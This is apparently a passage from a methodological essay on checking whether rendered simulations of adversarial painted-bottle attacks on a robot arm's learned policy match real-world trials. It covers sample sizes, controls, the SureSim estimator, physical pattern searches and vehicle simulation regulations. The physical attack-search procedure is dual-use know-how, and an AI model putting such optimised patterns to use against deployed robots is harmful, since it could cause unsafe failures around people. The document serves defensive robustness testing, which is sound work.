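$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left[\frac{b+c}{n}-\left(\frac{b-c}{n}\right)^2\right]} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.60-0.25}{60}} \approx 0.15$$

If the added failure is exactly 50 points across thousands of simulated runs, the simulator only just passes with a tolerance of 15 points. If it is 55 points, the gap could be anywhere from −20 to +10 points, so the result is undecided. With this much variation, a perfectly accurate simulator needs about 160 conditions to have an 80% chance of passing.

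The tolerance can be wider for overstatement than for understatement. A simulator that understates an attack's effect can lead someone to deploy an unsafe policy, while one that overstates it mostly wastes effort. A tester might accept an overstatement of 25 points but an understatement of only 10.

### Drawing the conditions

A computer should draw the conditions at random from the range the claim covers, because people who choose positions by hand tend to pick ones where the arm works well, and the usual formulas for uncertainty assume random draws. The tester prints the list before the session, places the objects as close to the listed positions as possible, then measures their actual positions and enters those in the simulator.

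Rendering errors may be largest at the edges of the range, where the bottle is far away, dimly lit or visible only from the side. Yuan and Zhang's results by distance and angle showed that a good overall figure can hide such errors. Extra trials at the edges help find these errors but would distort an unweighted average. Suppose the robot spends 80% of its time in the middle of the range and 20% at the edges, and the tester runs 60 conditions in each. If the added failure is 30 points in the middle and 60 at the edges, the unweighted average is 45. The average weighted by the robot's time is 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 60, or 36.

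### Three bottles in both worlds

Each condition needs at least three runs on the real robot and three in simulation, one each with a clean bottle, a control texture and the optimised texture. The clean bottle shows how often the policy fails without an attack, and whether the simulator reproduces that failure rate. The control shows how much harm comes from an unfamiliar surface alone. A good control uses the same paper, varnish and colours as the attack. Shuffling blocks of the optimised pattern is one way to make one, since it keeps the colours but destroys most of the arrangement.

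Bagley and colleagues used two baselines in their tests of person detectors, a black screen and a patch of random noise. The screen and the cardboard figures did not move, so every pattern appeared in the same place, on a figure in the same pose. When they repeated the comparison with real people, they warned that matching frames could not be compared directly, because people cannot repeat a pose exactly.

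A screen beside the can would give a robot tester the same control, since the pattern could change between runs without anyone touching the scene. But a screen emits light, has no printing errors and can't wrap around a bottle. Screen trials can narrow down the candidates with little effort, but the final trials still need the printed object.

### Order, scoring and records

The order of the three bottles should be random within each condition. Motors warm up, daylight moves across the table, and a camera may reset its exposure when someone reconnects it. If all the control runs happen in the morning and all the attack runs in the afternoon, any of these changes can look like an effect of the paint.

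Testers should also repeat some runs without changing anything. In Cowling's accidental repeat with the SO-101 arm, the outcome changed at four of ten positions. Without measuring this variation, a tester can't tell whether a mismatch between a real run and its simulated counterpart comes from rendering error or ordinary randomness.

Complete blinding is difficult because whoever resets the table can see which bottle is on it. Scoring is easier to protect from bias. The arm's joint sensors can show whether the gripper came within a set distance of the can, or a second person can score videos in which software has covered the bottle. The rules for discarding a run, for example after a lost camera connection, should be written down before the trials and apply equally to all three bottles.

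Counting failures alone misses some disagreements between simulated and real trials. If the simulated gripper goes to the painted bottle but the real one drops the can, both runs count as failures even though the simulator predicted the wrong failure. In a benchmarking proposal from NVIDIA, Yang and colleagues suggest recording the type of failure, such as a missed grasp, a dropped object or a target out of reach. They also propose a statistic that measures how much a set of simulated paths differs from a set of real ones. They describe plans for real experiments but report none.

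The report should give the number of runs and failures for each bottle in each part of the range, and include every pattern the tester built. Bagley and colleagues also ran physical tests of their patches on detectors they had not used to design them, but left out the results because the patches didn't transfer well enough. Those results would have helped anyone estimating how often such attacks work on an unfamiliar system.

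### After a change

A new camera, a different exposure mode, a retrained policy or an updated renderer can change the gap between simulation and reality, so the old validation may no longer apply. As a quick first check, the tester can run the new policy on stored photographs and renders. The tester can then repeat a random sample of the original conditions, and the full set if the results have changed.

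A retrained policy needs a new search as well. The old bottle was chosen to exploit a weakness in the old policy, so if it no longer causes failures, retraining may have removed that weakness or replaced it with another. Repeating only the old trials would make both cases look like an improvement.

### How many real runs

For a failure rate p and a margin of error E, the number of runs needed for a 95% interval is roughly

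$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{E^2}$$

At a failure rate of 50%, a margin of error of 10 percentage points requires about 96 trials, and a margin of 5 points requires about 384, because halving the margin takes four times as many trials. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) reports that most studies test a policy in about 20 to 40 real trials. With 30 trials and a 50% failure rate, the margin is 18 points.

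These numbers are per bottle, so testing three bottles under 96 conditions takes 288 real runs, or a little over 14 hours at three minutes per run. The margin of error for added failure can be wider than for either rate, because it combines the uncertainty of both.

When no run fails, the formula gives a margin of zero, which is obviously wrong. The 95% upper limit is instead the failure rate at which n successes in a row would have only a 5% chance of happening:

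$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n}$$

For 30 runs, p is 9.5%, so a robot that has completed all 30 may still fail about once in ten runs under the same range of conditions.

Results also generalize only across the factors that the trials vary. After 384 runs beside one bottle, a tester knows that bottle's failure rate well but little about other bottles from the same search. To estimate the typical failure rate for bottles from that search, the tester has to repeat the search several times, print a bottle from each and divide the runs among them.

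### Combining a few real runs with many simulated ones

Badithela and colleagues developed a method called SureSim to reduce the number of real runs. It starts with the simulated average over many conditions, then corrects it using conditions tested in both worlds. In its simplest form, the estimate is

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} S_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i-S_i)$$

S is a simulated outcome and Y is a real one. The first term is the average simulated outcome over N conditions tested only in simulation. The second is the average difference between real and simulated outcomes in n paired trials. The main version of SureSim also includes the paired trials in the first average, which makes little difference when N is large.

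Badithela and colleagues tested a Diffusion Policy that had learned to put a toy tomato on a plate with other objects in place of the tomato. They gave partial credit, from 0 for no grasp to 1 for a completed task. On 60 paired objects, the average score was 0.246 in reality and 0.188 in simulation, a difference of 0.058. The simulated average on 700 additional objects was 0.174, so the simplest form of the estimate puts the real average at 0.174 + 0.058 = 0.232.

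A constant error in the simulator cancels out because it appears in both terms. The simulator can be badly wrong on average and still be useful, as long as its error is similar across conditions. The correction term also directly estimates the simulator's error, which a validation has to measure anyway.

SureSim works for any outcome with a fixed minimum and maximum, so a tester can use it to estimate added failure. For each condition, the outcome is 1 if the arm fails only beside the painted bottle, −1 if it fails only beside the control, and 0 otherwise. Adding 1 and dividing by 2 converts this to the 0-to-1 scale that SureSim uses.

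The method requires the paired and additional conditions to come from the same range. This was only approximately true in the experiments. The paired objects were about 120 real items, mostly toy food and kitchenware, while the additional ones came from a library of 3D models. For π0, the simulated average was 0.820 on the paired objects and 0.772 on the additional ones, which suggests that the library objects were harder. With a real average of 0.825, the estimate comes to about 0.78. A tester who varies only positions and lighting can avoid this by drawing all the conditions from one list and choosing at random which to test on the real robot.

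Simulator tuning also has to finish before the paired trials begin. Badithela and colleagues adjusted the simulated lighting until the policy performed as well as possible. That is reasonable for a test of new objects, but in a test of lighting it could remove the conditions that make the policy perform poorly.

### When the simulated runs help

Simulated runs are worth adding only if they make the estimate more precise. Since the paired and additional trials are separate, their variances add up:

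$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu)=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(S)}{N}+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(Y-S)}{n}$$

With unlimited simulation, the first term disappears. Using only the n real trials would give a variance of Var(Y)/n, so simulation helps if Var(Y − S) is smaller than Var(Y). Writing σ for a standard deviation and ρ for the correlation between paired outcomes, the condition becomes

$$\sigma_Y^2+\sigma_S^2-2\rho\,\sigma_Y\sigma_S<\sigma_Y^2 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \rho>\frac{\sigma_S}{2\sigma_Y}$$

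If real and simulated outcomes vary equally, the correlation between individual paired trials of one policy has to exceed 0.5. The correlations of 0.9 and above reported in validation studies are usually between averages for several policies, so they don't show that this condition holds.

Three of the experiments illustrate the condition:

| Experiment | Correlation | Variance of real scores | Variance of real minus simulated | Real trials saved |
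|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Policy, new objects | 0.72 | 0.104 | 0.054 | Over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | Over 20% |
| π0, three starting positions | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | None |

Judging by the variances, unlimited simulation could save up to 48% of real trials in the first experiment (1 − 0.054/0.104) and 35% in the second. The actual savings were smaller, partly because SureSim's intervals are deliberately conservative so that they remain valid with small samples and without assuming a particular data distribution. In the first experiment, the 90% interval shrank from 0.187 to 0.160. Since an interval's width falls roughly with the square root of the number of trials, real testing alone would have needed about 82 objects instead of 60 to reach the same width.

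A saving of a quarter is useful but modest, and it took a lot of preparation. Each real score in the first experiment was an average over five starting positions, so 60 objects required 300 real runs. Badithela and colleagues also had to make a 3D model of every real object and recreate the arm, cameras and room in the simulator.

The two π0 experiments used the same policy and simulator, and differed only in that the second left out one difficult starting position. The remaining positions were so easy that the real score averaged 0.983, which left almost no variation for the simulator to predict. The correlation therefore depends on the range of conditions as well as on the simulator, so a tester can't reuse a correlation from someone else's study.

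Rendered attacks can run into the same problem at the other end of the scale. If a painted bottle makes the simulated arm fail under every condition, S is always 1. The simulated average is 1, the correction is the real average minus 1, and the estimate is just the real average, so the thousands of simulated runs contribute nothing. For SureSim to save any real trials, the simulation has to separate the conditions where the bottle makes the arm fail from those where it doesn't.

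Randomness in the policy also limits how many real runs simulation can save. Suppose a policy succeeds 90% of the time under half the conditions and 50% under the other half. Its real outcomes have a variance of 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21. Even a perfect simulator can't predict which individual runs will fail, so an average variance of (0.09 + 0.25)/2, or 0.17, remains within the two groups. Perfect simulation would therefore save at most 19% of the real runs. Getting near that limit requires averaging many simulated runs for each real one, because a single simulated run adds its own randomness. Badithela and colleagues averaged 20 simulated runs from slightly different positions around each real starting point, and used the same random seed in simulation and on the real robot.

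Giving the simulation less weight would help when the correlation is low. If the formula uses λS in place of S, the best λ reduces the variance to (1 − ρ²) times that of real testing alone, so in theory any correlation helps. But the tester has to estimate λ from the same small set of pairs. Badithela and colleagues tested a related method, called control variates, and found signs that its intervals missed the true average more often than they should as the number of simulated trials grew. They also offer a hedged version of SureSim, which splits the permitted error between the combined interval and one from real trials alone. This version is slightly less precise, but it protects a tester who doesn't know in advance whether the simulator will help.

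A pilot with 20 or 30 pairs of real and rendered runs gives a rough estimate of how much the real outcomes vary and how much the differences within pairs vary. If the differences vary more, further real runs are a better use of the time.

### An average says little about the worst case

SureSim guarantees that its interval contains the average over the sampled conditions with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The guarantee doesn't cover the worst condition. Suppose one bottle design in 50 makes the arm fail every time and the others never do. The average failure rate is 2%, and an interval from 0% to 6% would be correct. But an attacker would use the harmful design, so a buyer who read the interval as a limit on what an attacker could do would be badly wrong.

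The guarantee can cover an optimised bottle if the tester finalises the design before the validation trials. The interval then describes the average effect of that bottle over the range of positions and lights. If the tester uses those trials to pick the most harmful of ten bottles, the guarantee no longer holds, and the chosen bottle needs fresh trials.

### Evidence for each claim

The four kinds of claim need very different amounts of real testing. The numbers below are based on failure rates near 50%, except those for added failure, which are based on the variation in the 60-condition example.

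| Claim | Real trials needed | Use of the rendered trials |
|---|---|---|
| Existence: the attack works on the real robot | Painted and control bottles under about ten random conditions | Finding a bottle worth building |
| Rate: it works this often | About 96 random conditions for ±10 points, or 384 for ±5 | Replacing some real trials, if paired outcomes agree closely enough |
| Ranking: it harms policy A more than policy B | Both policies with both bottles, under about 140 conditions each to detect a 20-point difference in added failure | Choosing which policies and changes to compare |
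| Absence: no such attack causes serious trouble | A search on the real robot, as well as trials of the strongest rendered attacks | Trying far more patterns than anyone could build |

For an existence claim, suppose the arm runs once beside the painted bottle and once beside the control under each of ten conditions. It fails beside the painted bottle under five conditions and never beside the control. If the bottles were equally harmful, each failure would be equally likely with either bottle, and the chance that all five would occur with the painted one would be 1 in 32. That is reasonable evidence from 20 runs, fewer than the 30 that Lee and colleagues used per object and setting.

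A claim that a robot has no weaknesses needs a physical search, because a rendered search misses weaknesses that depend on effects the renderer leaves out, such as glare. Building and testing the strongest rendered attacks doesn't fill this gap, because the renderer influenced which patterns were chosen.

A physical search can be fairly quick if it starts with single images. The tester shows patterns on a screen, photographs them with the robot's camera and measures how far each one shifts the policy's predicted movement. Software then proposes new patterns similar to the most harmful ones. Testing ten patterns per round for 50 rounds requires 500 photographs but no arm movements. The tester then prints the few most harmful patterns and tests them in complete runs. A second search can vary the position, colour and brightness of a lamp.

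Testing the search itself also helps. The tester can run it on an older policy with a known weakness, or train a policy to react to a particular marking, and see whether the search finds the flaw. If it doesn't, finding nothing in the new policy is little evidence that the policy is robust. Even if the search passes this test, a null result shows only that a search of this kind and length found no attack that made the policy fail more often than a stated rate.

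### What vehicle regulators require

Carmakers already have to justify their simulated tests to an authority. In the EU, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers the approval of fully automated vehicles for certain uses, such as shuttles on fixed routes. One part of it deals with the credibility of simulation, and its main requirements translate easily to a rendered robot test:

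| EU requirement | Equivalent for the painted bottle |
|---|---|
| Define where the simulation can be used | List the distances, angles, lamps and materials covered by real trials |
| Justify the tolerance between simulation and reality | Explain why a 15-point error in added failure is acceptable |
| Store every version used and trace results to it | Keep the renderer, scene files, camera settings and policy together |
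| Find the inputs that influence the results most | Vary gloss, exposure and camera position in the renderer and compare failure rates |
| Estimate uncertainty and add safety margins | Demand a better simulated result than the real one required |
| Allow the authority to run physical tests | Let another laboratory test the same bottle |

Safety margins are rare in robot studies but simple to apply. Suppose a developer will accept an increase of at most 20 percentage points in the real robot's failure rate, and validation shows that the simulator may understate the increase by up to 12 points. The simulated increase must then be 8 points or less.

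The EU regulation sets no minimum correlation. The manufacturer defines the required level of agreement while analysing the simulator, then has to show that the simulator achieves it. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended the regulation in March 2026 to add detailed tests for automated valet parking, but left the text on simulation unchanged.

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. The rules were issued as two texts, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26, to suit countries with different approval systems. Manufacturers must ensure that virtual testing tools meet strict credibility criteria, according to UN News (2026). The rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety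 management, monitoring of vehicles in use, and a safety case (a structured argument that the system is safe enough) than on fixed test methods and pass marks, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

Regulators haven't settled how large the margins should be. They are also discussing virtual tests as an alternative to physical ones in other vehicle rules. GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing* (2026) records that uncertainties, safety margins and credibility levels still required agreement after a workshop in May 2026. Feedback from a workshop on the same subject, also on GlobalAutoRegs, lists all three as outstanding.

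The vehicle rules are a weaker guide to optimised attacks, which the EU's section on simulation doesn't mention. The EU text asks manufacturers to validate the simulator in enough scenarios to show that it will behave the same way in others. This is a reasonable aim for rain or low sun, which resemble conditions engineers have already measured, but agreement between simulated and real results in ordinary scenes is weak evidence that they will agree for attack patterns.

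Robot manipulation has no comparable scheme for rendered tests. Researchers choose their own range of conditions, seldom state a tolerance in advance, and don't have to let anyone else repeat the physical trials. There is also no equivalent of the EU's reporting duty for vehicle manufacturers, who must notify authorities of serious incidents without delay and show every year that performance on the road is consistent with the assessment before sale. Similar records for a warehouse robot arm would show whether the failures predicted in simulation occurred.

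However, physical checks are much easier for an arm than for a car. A bench test takes minutes, needs no test track and can be stopped with a button. A laboratory that already has the robot and the rendered scene could run a 96-condition trial with three bottles in about two working days.
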